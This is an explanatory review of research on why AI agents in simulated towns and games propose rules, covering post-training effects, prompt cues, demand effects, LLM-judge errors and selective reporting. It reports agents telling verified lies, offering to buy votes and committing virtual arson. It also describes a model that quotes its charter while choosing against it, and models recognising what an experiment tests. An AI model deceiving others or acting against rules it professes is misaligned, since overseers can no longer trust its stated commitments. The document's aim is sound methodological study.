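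Comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with tuned versions of it would isolate the effect of post-training as a whole. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for groups of models. It tested seven openly available families of small models before post-training, after training on example responses, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200-round games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player can gain more by letting the others cooperate. The models could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

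Post-training made longer histories more harmful to cooperation. When the visible history grew from two rounds to 40, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after the second stage of post-training and 11 after the third. In the game most like GovSim's lake, players chose either to hold back from a shared resource or to take more. With 40 rounds visible, base models held back in 62–68% of decisions, depending on the payoffs, and fully tuned models in 20–26%.

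The base models' choices barely changed when cooperating meant giving up more of their own payoff, which suggests that payoffs had little influence on them. The tuned models' choices depended more on payoffs. These results don't show that pretraining makes models public-spirited and post-training makes them selfish. An agent that responds to incentives is more likely to overfish, but it may also be more likely to see why the group needs a limit. The experiment can't test this because the players couldn't send each other messages.

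Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, did study messages. They gave 10,000 Moltbook posts to pairs of small models, one replying to the post and the other replying to the reply. Four of the models shared the same Llama base but had different post-training. The researchers used a list of phrases to count how often replies softened a claim. One version, trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, softened claims in 34% of its replies to another copy of itself but 16% of its replies to versions with a different kind of post-training. This gap was larger than any the researchers found when comparing similar models from four developers.

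The phrase list is a rough measure that agreed only moderately with an LLM judge on these models. Still, the result complicates comparisons between developers' models, such as Emergence World's, because post-training alone can produce large differences in how agents talk. An agent's style may also depend on who it is talking to, so the same model could behave differently in a mixed town.

None of these experiments isolates governance talk. Liu and colleagues measured choices in games, and Zhang and colleagues measured cautious phrasing in tuned models only. Researchers could get much closer by having the base and tuned models from the seven families continue the same village transcript, then counting how often each model proposes rules. If the base models proposed rules as often as the tuned ones, pretraining would be the more likely source of the governance talk.

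### Why copies agree

Training also affects what can be inferred when a group of agents agrees. In the same multi-agent research as the pricing game, Anthropic found that copies of a model often made identical choices even when they had many options. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which computes realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself.

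If thirty people independently picked the same name, that would be strong evidence that something about the task made that name fitting. The same result from thirty copies of one model is much weaker evidence, because the same quirk of training could affect every copy. If the copies haven't read each other's messages, their choices are thirty samples of what one model does with one prompt, rather than thirty separate judgements of whether the name is good. The samples are not evidence of what would happen with a different model or a differently worded prompt.

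This helps explain how a modest tendency can become a town's policy. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of proposing a council in a given setting. Among ten copies, there is an 89% chance that at least one will propose it. The other nine have the same training, so the proposal is likely to resemble something they could have written, and they may approve it for that reason. Shared training, along with agreeableness, probably contributed to the near-unanimous votes in the Claude town.

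Using models from different developers reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models from different families and countries a series of everyday dilemmas in which each option expressed a value. Their choices were distributed almost identically, with correlations close to 1. Shared training text and similar post-training could both explain this, so if ten such models all called for a vote, their agreement could come from what their training had in common.

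### Stated values and actions

A researcher looking for dispositions could ask an agent how a group should make decisions. The answer would be useful only if it stayed consistent when the question was reworded and if it predicted what the agent does in a group.

*Knowing But Not Doing* also gave the models a standard questionnaire about personal values and compared their answers with their choices in the dilemmas. The correlation was 0.3, so stated values accounted for only about 9% of the variation in choices. The link was also weak in people, with a correlation of 0.4, or 16% of the variation. The models' choices were so similar to each other that randomness probably doesn't explain why the questionnaire predicted them badly.

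Wording is another difficulty. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that Rozen and colleagues found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers ask about them. It also reports that Gu and colleagues found that the preferences models stated differed substantially from the ones their choices revealed.

There seem to be limits to how far models' values can shift. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) made models choose between two competing values, then applied pressure or reframed the question to try to change their choices. The paper calls the limited change it found "bounded plasticity". Pressure and reframing sometimes pushed the same value in opposite directions. The paper also found that a model could act in line with a value it didn't endorse. An LLM judge produced all the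 measurements, though the researchers checked the judge against people and the models' own ratings.

The clearest gap between words and actions comes from an experiment with an actual charter. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about a fictional trading business, including the seven-clause charter its dispatchers follow when assigning ships. The models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In later cases where the two conflicted, one of the models followed the charter 90% of the time.

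Baines and colleagues repeated the second step but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In ordinary conversation, however, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as much as the first model's did. In a variation that used reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter while reasoning but then chose the more profitable ship.

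What that model said counts as invoking rules under the definition of governance talk. Someone who read only its conversations would think it was committed to those rules, but it usually broke them when making decisions. Similarly, agents in the Claude town passed standards for truthful claims but also told the highest number of verified lies. Researchers who want to know whether an agent is disposed to govern therefore need to look at what it does after it talks about rules, including whether it follows a rule it proposed.

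The experiment also shows that the effects of training text can be fragile. Kutasov and colleagues' constitution documents kept their effect through later training, but that training mostly supported the same goals. Baines and colleagues' later examples worked against the charter, and a few were enough to override it. Even if pretraining gives models a tendency to propose councils, a little post-training on unrelated work could suppress it while leaving the model able to write eloquently about councils when asked.

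### Playing a role or having a preference

Researchers disagree about what an agent's behaviour reveals about the underlying model. On one reading, an agent that proposes a council is playing a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who has learned to write many characters. Post-training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant, and users talk to that character.

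As one piece of evidence, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about hiding "my secret goal of", and the model completed it with "making paperclips". An AI obsessed with paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk, and they consider it very unlikely that post-training taught Claude this goal. The model supplied what an AI with a secret would say in a familiar kind of story. An agent whose prompt calls it a citizen of a new town could write a charter in the same way.

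Roles can outweigh incentives. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. In scenarios where the payoffs favoured pollution, agents given descriptions of their roles' motives almost never settled on the polluting outcome, even when they could see the full payoff table. When the researchers removed the descriptions and showed the payoffs, agents running on two Qwen models reached that outcome 65–90% of the time, but agents running on Llama behaved much the same under all conditions. All of the models were small, and each game lasted one round with no discussion, but the result is a reason not to treat a role's behaviour as the model's own preference.

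On the other reading, models have preferences that they carry from one setting to another. In utility theory, which some researchers have applied to language models, this means ranking outcomes consistently. A model that prefers voting to a single leader, and a single leader to no organisation, should also prefer voting to no organisation, whatever the wording. There is some evidence of stability. Kwon and Zou's model families kept their favourite subjects when the researchers split the openings in different ways, and Kutasov and colleagues' training improved behaviour in situations unlike any in the training data. But these results don't establish that models rank political arrangements consistently, which none of the experiments measured.

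The two readings overlap, because a character can have stable preferences and post-training aims to make the same character appear in every conversation. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to describe the assistant's preferences in ordinary human terms. They leave open whether the underlying model has goals beyond those of the characters it writes. Governance talk can't settle that question, because the most familiar characters in a story about a new town would propose rules even if the model had no such goals.

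How far a tendency extends matters more for predicting behaviour than whether to call it a role. GPT-5.2's tendency to turn open questions into frameworks persisted across prompts, which makes it the best candidate for a disposition so far, but the disposition is to write procedures on almost any subject. Showing a disposition to govern would require evidence that the same model proposes rules for its own group under several roles and wordings, including roles that give it no reason to do so.

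Baines and colleagues used another test that would suit sandboxes. They made models sacrifice more and more to follow the charter and observed when the models stopped following it. Models whose later training didn't conflict with the charter kept following it as the sacrifice grew, while the one whose later training included 2% contrary examples followed it less and less. A town could likewise make each proposal use up energy or credits that agents need to survive. A model that was only continuing a familiar story might still make proposals, since characters in stories make sacrifices too, so the test would work best in a plain workspace that doesn't suggest such a story.

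## Testing whether the sandbox supplies the idea

A sandbox can suggest a story about governance in several ways, most simply through names. A role called "mediator" implies disputes, and a place called "town hall" implies public meetings. Calling the agents "citizens" of a "society" suggests rights, duties and probably elections, whereas calling them a "team" suggests a job to finish. Tool descriptions also add hints, even when the model never uses the tools.

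Scarcity is more complicated because it both recalls familiar stories and gives agents a practical reason to make rules. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing two sandboxes. One would be a plain workspace where agents keep overwriting each other's files, so they have a reason to make rules but few hints from the setting. The other would be a settlers' village with unlimited water, which recalls the stories but creates little practical need for rules.

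A model may also recognise that it is in a simulation and infer what the researcher hopes to see, which produces a demand effect. In an experiment published in 1959, the psychologist Martin Orne told one class of students that hypnosis makes a person's dominant hand go rigid, which isn't true. When he later hypnotised volunteers from that class, they tended to develop a rigid dominant hand, while volunteers from a class that hadn't heard the claim did not. The first group may not have been faking, since they had been taught that hypnotised people behave this way.

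If a language model recognises a simulated society, it may continue in the genre it has learned. This could produce a similar effect without any desire to please.

### A review of 576 simulations

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, examined how often researchers' own prompts could produce the social behaviour they report. The first version reviewed 41 papers. A revision from September 2026 covers 576 simulations from 350 papers. The title is an acronym for six requirements:

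- Profile: agents differ in background, preferences or ways of thinking.
- Interaction: agents respond to what other agents do, not to a summary that the researchers wrote.
- Memory: agents keep information from one round to the next.
- Minimal control: the prompts contain what the simulation needs to run and don't steer agents towards the expected result.
- Unawareness: agents can't tell what the experiment is testing.
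- Realism: researchers compare the results with data about people, not only with a theory.

Zhou and colleagues apply these requirements to simulations of human society and exempt studies that are only about how a group of machines behaves, which is the question here. The requirements of minimal control and unawareness are still useful, because they concern whether a behaviour came from the agents or the experimenter.

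To test whether models are unaware of a simulation's purpose, the researchers showed six recent models the original instructions from each simulation and asked them to name the phenomenon under study. The models named it correctly in 65.2% of cases. They can therefore often work out the purpose when asked, but agents usually aren't asked during a run.

To test minimal control, Zhou and colleagues had six models judge whether the instructions steered agents towards the expected result. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the instructions, but GPT-5.6 flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 flagged 27%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models agreed only moderately with people, partly because they often mistook ordinary personality descriptions for steering. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, repeats the 50.6% figure in *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) without mentioning that language models made the judgements.

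Two of the review's categories are closest to governance talk:

| Category | Purpose guessed | Instructions flagged as steering |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of norms, institutions and culture | 62.5% | 49% |
| Open-ended agent societies | 25% | 56% |
| All 576 simulations | 65.2% | 50.6% |

The category for norms and institutions includes collaborative law-making and a Hobbesian social contract. The purpose of open-ended societies, such as Smallville and Moltbook, seems much harder to guess, but they may have no single purpose. The category also has only ten simulations and, judging by the percentages, probably only eight of them had usable prompts.

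Meeting the requirements doesn't show that an idea came from the agents. In the first version of the review, the Smallville paper was one of only four that met all six, even though Park and colleagues had written Sam's run for mayor into his memory. The requirements apply to the whole design, so a paper can meet them even when researchers planted an idea in a single agent.

### What changed in the reruns

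Zhou and colleagues also reran five published experiments with changes to meet their requirements:

| Experiment | Main change | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed the news at the end | 33% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading a list | 61% of outcomes fitted the theory of social balance | 34% |
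| Passing on a message | Removed "as accurately as possible" | Meaning lasted longer | Meaning faded faster |
| Following the crowd | Agents heard others' views in conversation instead of reading a list of answers | Agents changed their answers more often | Less often |
| Making friends | Agents met each other instead of reading how many friends each one had | A few agents became very popular | Same pattern |

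The fake-news experiment is the clearest test of a prompt because the researchers removed a single instruction. Agents had been copying that instruction into their reasoning before endorsing the news. Without that instruction, agents more often asked for independent verification.

The experiment on friends and enemies tested a theory that groups of three settle into stable, or "balanced", patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original version, agents sometimes cited the theory by name in their reasoning. This is more direct evidence of a demand effect than a correct guess about the purpose. When Zhou and colleagues tested their changes separately, hiding the purpose reduced the share of balanced outcomes by 26 percentage points, and giving agents different personalities reduced it by 14.

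The size of the overall drop is less certain. The revised design also replaced a forced choice between "negative" and "positive" with free descriptions, which a program then scored. The revised result was 10.9% in the paper's first version and 34.4% in the later one, so it depended heavily on the details of the redesign.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reported effects "frequently evaporate or reverse". That claim is stronger than these results support, since four of the five effects weakened and one survived. None of the five experiments concerned governance, and where the model used in a rerun is identified, it is an old one such as GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3. The results give us a reason to suspect that prompts produce some governance talk, but we can't estimate how much from them.

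### Writing prompts without hints

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shall We Team Up*, had already tried to keep hints out of their prompts by omitting suggestions such as "you may cooperate" and revealing phrases such as "price war". They then tested whether agents, mostly running on GPT-4, would cooperate anyway in three competitive situations.

In one experiment, two firms set prices for the same product. Competition would push the price to 6, and the firms would earn the most together at 8. Firms that couldn't communicate settled at about 7 after 400 rounds. Firms that could talk about any subject began agreeing on prices within 30 rounds and ended up close to 8.

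In another game, 24 players each picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won a dollar. Tied players each got a dollar, so the group won the most if everyone picked the same number. The players' choices moved closer together with more rounds of discussion. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to cooperate, all the players picked the same number after one round.

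The third situation was an evacuation, in which agents that could talk spread out more evenly among the exits.

Comparing prompts with and without the instruction is the strongest part of the study. It shows that the instruction had a large effect and that some cooperation happened without it. Wu and colleagues also argue that the slow change shows the agents were learning from events instead of recalling a known solution. This is less convincing, because two firms could know all about price-fixing and still need many rounds to trust each other.

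A model can also still recognise the situation when a phrase is left out. The number game is a textbook example, and 33 was the most common choice both for GPT-4 without discussion and among some 61,000 *New York Times* readers who played it. In Anthropic's later pricing game, an agent itself warned of a "price war" in the first round. Wu and colleagues call their study a proof of concept because they relied mainly on one version of GPT-4. When they tried the number game with Claude 3 Sonnet, the players' choices converged after one round of discussion and then spread out again.

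In a simulated town, this approach would mean deleting words such as "citizen", "society" and "town hall". If the agents then stopped proposing laws, we would know that the deleted words mattered as a group, but not which ones mattered or whether another model would have reacted the same way.

### The same cue can affect models differently

No simulation researcher seems to have published a direct reply to Zhou and colleagues' review. The closest is *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which points out that changing the format can alter what agents do, even when the meaning stays the same. This problem also affects reruns.

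The researchers' main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, but if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. They told agents to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and presented the same description of the game as either a paragraph or a bulleted list. For agents running GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list.

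The gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Someone who tested only DeepSeek would conclude that the format doesn't matter. Describing the game in moral terms generally increased cooperation, while changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds made little difference.

In their revision, Zhou and colleagues checked whether ordinary rewording could explain their results. When they paraphrased the fake-news prompts without changing the meaning, the original and revised designs still differed by 16 points, compared with 23 before. This makes it more likely that the instruction itself caused the difference.

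### An experiment to separate the causes

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that seeing a pattern in a simulation isn't enough to identify the rule that produced it. It measures what happens when researchers change the proposed cause, and checks whether the effect holds across models and wordings. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) uses a similar approach in simulated social media, varying how much information agents receive and what they see others doing.

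For governance talk, researchers could cross three factors, which means testing every combination of them:

- Social theme: the agents are either villagers or contributors to a software project.
- Governance machinery: they either have tools for proposals and votes or the same number of unrelated tools.
- Model: at least two, preferably from different developers.

Everything else should stay the same, including the number of agents, their memory and the underlying problem. For example, both groups could share a store with the same capacity, called a granary in the village and a disk in the workspace. The researchers would then count how many rules the agents propose per thousand messages. Three quantities follow from these rates:

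framing effect = rate with the cue − rate without it, for the same model

model effect = one model's rate − another's, in the same setting

interaction = framing effect for one model − framing effect for the other

The cue can be the theme or the machinery, with the other held fixed. Here is an example with invented rates:

| | Workspace, no voting | Village, no voting | Workspace, voting | Village, voting |
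|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| Model B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Without voting tools, the village theme adds 8 proposals per thousand messages for model A (10 − 2) and 2 for model B (10 − 8). The interaction is the difference between these two effects, which is 6.

The difference between the models depends on the setting. Model B makes 6 more proposals than Model A in the bare workspace, the two make the same number in the village without voting, and A makes 16 more in the village with voting. A study that used only the village with voting would suggest that A is far more inclined toward governance, but one that used only the bare workspace would suggest that B is more inclined. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 might differ in this way, but nobody has run both models in both settings.

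Theme and machinery can also interact, depending on how we measure their effects. For model A, voting tools raise the number of proposals from 2 to 6 in the workspace and from 10 to 30 in the village. The cues seem to reinforce each other if we count added proposals, because the tools add 4 in the workspace and 20 in the village. If we measure effects as multiples, there is no interaction, because the tools triple the rate in both places. Researchers should therefore publish the rate for every combination, not only the effects they calculate from those rates.

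Counting proposals per thousand messages adjusts for some models talking much more than others. The count must include proposals that agents submit through a voting tool. Otherwise, adding the tool could appear to reduce rule-making when agents had only moved their proposals out of the chat. Replies and votes shouldn't count as new proposals.

The researchers should also treat each run as one observation, as Ye and colleagues did. At that study's 30 runs per condition, testing two models in four settings would take 240 runs. Each theme needs several versions, so the social theme might be presented as a village, a ship and a space colony. If results from these three differed from each other as much as they differed from the workspace results, they would reflect particular words or stories rather than social themes in general.

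### What existing studies cover

Existing studies cover parts of this design, though none measures the three quantities:

| Setting | Closest studies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace, no voting | Eichhorn and colleagues, 13 models | No count of proposed rules |
| Workspace, voting | None | No data |
| Social theme, no voting | Piatti and colleagues; Rehm's comparison runs, 8 models | No count of proposed rules |
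| Social theme, voting | Rehm, 8 models; Akkil and colleagues, 4 models | Prompts also invited or told agents to propose rules |

Rehm's experiment comes closest to testing this because it ran the same eight models on the same lakes with and without the power to pass laws. Even with a count of the rules that agents suggested in chat, the difference between the two conditions would combine the effect of the law-making tool with the effect of the invitation to use it.

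Other studies changed one factor at a time. For example, Emergence World changed the model, and Project Sid changed the village's goal. The note in Eichhorn and colleagues' otherwise empty folder shows that even in a workspace, a small cue can matter a lot.

The missing setting, a workspace with voting tools, would be especially informative. If agents on a coding project started passing laws because "submit proposal" was in their list of tools, the tools could produce governance without a story about a town. If the agents ignored the tools, the town theme would probably explain more of what happens in simulated towns.

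### No sandbox is neutral

A software workspace isn't neutral either, because it brings to mind coding guidelines, meeting notes and codes of conduct, which all contain rules. Removing more of the setting doesn't solve the problem, as Jones and Hauert's trials without a directive showed. The framing effect is therefore always relative to a particular baseline. In the invented example, the village theme adds 8 proposals for model A compared with the software workspace, but it might add fewer compared with a standards committee's workspace.

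Researchers also can't easily remove what the model already knows. Zhou and colleagues suggest using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie, which uses text up to 1930. Such a model wouldn't know about later social experiments, so it would be less likely to recognise a copy of one, but it would still know about parliaments, constitutions and village councils.

Ye and colleagues answer a broader version of this objection, that every scientific method is sensitive to how researchers use it. They agree, but reply that other fields have developed ways to check for this sensitivity. They also distinguish changes that should matter from changes that shouldn't. Placing agents in a village or letting them vote changes their situation, so if the proposals change too, we learn where the tendency appears. Switching the prompt from paragraphs to bullet points should make no difference.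 If that change alone made the proposals disappear, the original result would only show how the model responds to one prompt.

Researchers can also vary how easily the model can recognize the experiment. They could ask a separate copy of the model to guess the purpose of each prompt, then compare how agents behave under prompts that reveal the purpose and prompts that don't. If agents proposed rules only under the revealing prompts, that would suggest a demand effect. If they proposed rules just as often under the others, the explanation would have to be the theme, the tools, the practical problem or the model's training.

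## How observers select and label what they report

Even if a sandbox contained no hints, readers would learn about it only through observers' reports. Researchers decide what to count, how to label messages and which runs to write up, and journalists choose which excerpts to repeat. Emergence World is a good case for studying the effects of these choices because Akkil and colleagues published their scoring method, audited their own LLM judge and attracted wide press coverage.

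### What the scorecard counts

The scorecard has eleven indicators. Two measure governance directly, by counting votes and new constitutional articles. Three more depend partly on governance, because agents can add members or tools only through the town hall, and the indicator for questionable conduct includes offers to buy votes. The other six cover crime, exploration, tool use, public posts, relationships and the economy.

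No indicator measures science, although the prompt calls scientific exploration "the richest calling in Emergence World". The indicator for public posts counts them but doesn't record their subjects. Claude's agents published 193 blog posts, compared with 58 proposals and 32 new articles, so we know how many laws they passed but not whether they wrote mostly about laws, experiments or each other. If the scorecard had counted experiments, observers might have described the same town as a research institute.

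Some agents took up research. On day 12 in the mixed town, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions. It included four predictions to score later and cited four earlier papers by the town's agents. Akkil and colleagues give this as an example of behaviour that no single number captures well.

The ranking of the towns also depends on which measure of governance we use. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* gives the number of proposals in each town, which we can divide by the approximate number of days it lasted:

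| Town | Proposals | Days | Proposals per day | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 15 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Mixed | 59 | 15 | 3.9 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26 | 15 | 1.7 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Proposals are a better measure than articles of whether agents raise rules, because an article also needs other agents to agree. The Claude town added twice as many articles as the mixed town but made almost the same number of proposals. Grok's agents added no articles, yet they made proposals more often than Gemini's while they were alive.

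Akkil and colleagues also gave each town an overall label, and two of the five labels refer to governance. They called GPT-5-mini's town "dysfunction without governance", which they define as requiring an intact population. All ten agents had died, so the town fits their definition of "collapse" better. The label they chose draws attention to the lack of voting rather than to the deaths. They plan to have a language model apply the labels and to compare its choices with their own.

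### What a label gets wrong

Software can count votes exactly, but someone or something has to interpret messages. The LLM judge that Akkil and colleagues used to find deception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50. Their check of its flags gave these results:

| Town | Flags | Confirmed | False | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
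| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The audit confirmed 43% of the flags in the mixed town and 31% in the Gemini town. Of the flags that could be checked, it confirmed about 63% in both. None of the judge's 29 flags in the Claude town was false, though 11 concerned declared experiments. Because the judge's accuracy varied between towns, raw counts are a poor basis for comparing them.

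The judge made several kinds of error that could also affect a count of governance talk:

- It flagged true statements. An agent complained that Anvil had stolen credits and committed arson, which was correct, but the judge called the complaint a fabrication. A judge looking for governance talk might likewise react to the subject and flag "The town hall is two streets north."
- It confused categories, for example by labelling offers to buy votes as lies. With governance talk, it could confuse a personal plan ("I'll publish every Monday") with a rule for the group.
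- It flagged claims that no record could settle, such as an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger. A story about an imaginary parliament would pose a similar problem, because the records wouldn't show whether the agent meant it as a suggestion.
- It counted mentions and failed attempts as acts. The judge also labelled crimes, and its flags of all kinds came to 23 in GPT-5-mini's town, which had only two completed crimes and no deception flags. A governance judge with this fault could count one vote again each time an agent remembered it.

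The audit covered only the actions the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many lies the judge missed. Failed calls to the judge left up to 200 actions marked innocent in each of the Claude and Grok towns. The judge also received only the first 300 characters of each action's details, which would cut off most of a long charter.

Even a fairly accurate label can mislead when the theme is rare. Two invented rates show why. Suppose a judge catches 90% of governance messages (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of all other messages (its false-positive rate). If 2% of messages are really about governance, then:

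share of flags that are right = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 27%

Out of 10,000 messages, 200 are about governance and the judge flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800. The total is 670 flags, so governance appears to take up 6.7% of messages, more than three times its real share of 2%.

If governance made up 20% of messages instead, 82% of the flags would be right and the judge would flag 22% of messages. Suppose the lower rate came from a plain workspace and the higher one from a simulated town. Governance talk would be ten times as common in the town, but the judge would flag messages there only about three times as often. An unreliable label can therefore exaggerate governance talk in plain settings and hide much of the setting's effect.

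### Which run readers see

A rare result becomes likely if researchers run a simulation often enough. Suppose 3% of runs produce a striking constitution, another invented rate. The chance of at least one in 50 independent runs is:

1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%

A team could publish that run and leave out the other 49. The same calculation applies even if nobody hides anything, when 50 teams each run one simulation and only teams whose agents wrote a constitution think they have something to publish.

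Akkil and colleagues don't say how many times they ran each town or how they chose the representative run. The repeats make it unlikely that the Claude town's law-making was a fluke. But they released logs only for the representative runs, so outsiders can't check whether 32 new articles is typical.

The researchers also selected three episodes to describe at length: the Claude town's first laws, the Grok town's first fights, and Kade's revenge in the mixed town. Each illustrates something they wanted to explain, but an ordinary afternoon at the library would have been an equally real example of life in the towns.

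### From the researchers to the press

Later accounts mostly repeated the original crime totals accurately. Euronews (2026) matches them, with 183 crimes for Grok and "over 680" for Gemini. Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026) has 183 in the text and a rounded 180 in the headline. Huxiu's *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭。* (2026), a Chinese account of the five towns, includes dozens of attempted thefts in the 183, whereas Akkil and colleagues counted only crimes that succeeded.

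The voting figures were reported less accurately. In the Claude town, 98% of individual votes were in favour, but Gizmodo reports that the town passed 98% of its proposals, and Angelo describes all 332 votes as favourable. Angelo also leaves out the repeated runs, although Akkil and colleagues mentioned them in their post and said they were making no causal claims about the models.

Errors about the setting matter more here, because they can credit the agents with inventing something the developers supplied. Gizmodo writes that the models could "create distinct locations like libraries, town halls, and police stations", but these places were part of the town from the start. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) describes agents "set free" to hold town hall meetings and "form governments". Huxiu's account of the five towns says that Claude's agents wrote a constitution, but it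 says earlier that every town began with one. It also says that the role descriptions did not directly affect behaviour and that the agents chose their actions spontaneously, although Flora's description included an instruction to push for taxes.

That article even adds governance talk to a town that had very little. It describes GPT-5-mini's agents as starving while they held meetings and discussed plans to cooperate. The published results show very little activity of any kind, and Akkil and colleagues write that these agents did not coordinate.

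Journalists don't always favour governance, however. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that lists arson, theft, violence and self-deletion but no laws. The self-deletion was a vote in the mixed town, where agents proposed expelling Flora and Mira, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Akkil and colleagues highlighted this in their post, and it became one of the most repeated stories from the experiment. The town's agents cast more than 332 votes, most of which attracted no attention. The press seems to have picked up stories more for their drama than out of an interest in governance.

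In the Agent Village, residents' personal agents shared a forum. Cosmos Institute wrote only that the agents "worked on a living constitution". Huxiu's later article added that they drafted it spontaneously (自发), while acknowledging that residents had built the forum. The article quotes forum discussions that the organisers' report leaves out, so its writer may have had other evidence, but it doesn't identify who first suggested a constitution.

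One of those discussions is a better example of agents working out a limit for themselves. An agent called PoolParty proposed packaging the forum's conversations as content to sell. Others objected, and they argued for several rounds about where community discussion ended and commerce began. Huxiu also reports that two apparent participants in another discussion, FollowtheFlowers and Agent Plaza 03, were posting from the same account, so counting names would overstate how much agreement or disagreement there was.

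### Better ways to count

The simplest improvement is to count every topic, not only governance, and compare the counts with a baseline. Researchers could sort the public posts from the Claude and Gemini towns by subject, using posts by the same models in a plain workspace as the baseline. If rules took up the same share of posts in both towns, the Claude town's longer constitution would probably reflect how its agents behaved at the town hall rather than a preference for talking about rules.

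People should check the labels without knowing which model or setting a message came from. They also need to read messages that the judge did not flag, because that is the only way to estimate what it missed. When a theme is rare, they have to read many of these messages to find one that the judge missed. In the example with 10,000 messages, the judge misses 20 governance messages among 9,330 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 500 unflagged messages would contain about one.

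Researchers should also decide beforehand what would count as a result. Edge Esmeralda predicted that the Agent Village's agents would soon form norms and promised to link each of its predictions to a measurement, but the announcement gives no number that would show this one to be wrong. Cosmos Institute's later report does not score the predictions and leaves more deliberate research to the next version.

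The developer of another simulated world has proposed stricter thresholds. In this world, agents running on models from four companies share a limited resource and vote on rules. For each 30-day run, a language model will label every hypothesis about the agents as their own behaviour, a side effect of changes to the software, or ambiguous. If more than 30% are side effects, the developer will publish no findings about the agents from that run. A run counts as informative if at least 50% of the hypotheses are labelled as agent behaviour and less than 20% as side effects. Pseudonyms hide each agent's model from the judges.

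Fixed thresholds stop the developer from adjusting the standard to suit an exciting result, but they can still be badly chosen. In two trial runs, the system's average confidence was 0.425, below a cutoff of 0.5 that the developer had picked by hand and could not yet justify. The label for side effects covers changes to the software but not its permanent features. The developer left out tools for arson and other destruction because offering them invites crime. By the same reasoning, the voting system invites governance, so a run could pass every threshold without showing that agents would have thought of voting on their own.

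Publishing full logs would let others apply different labels. The logs need to include the repeats and the dull runs, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues' logs did, because if observers publish only one run, their choice of run still determines what readers see, even when its log is complete.

### Differences that selection can't explain

We hear about proposals because observers chose to count them, but that choice doesn't explain why Claude's agents made 58 and Gemini's made 26. The software recorded proposals the same way in both towns, and all ten agents in each town survived. The particular runs chosen could still have widened the gap by chance.

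Rehm's fishing experiment largely removes that doubt, because software checked every proposed law and the totals cover all 15 runs of each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made hundreds of valid proposals, while GPT-5.4 Nano made nine. Selecting certain runs, excerpts or headlines could not have produced that gap, though differences in coding ability may explain part of it.
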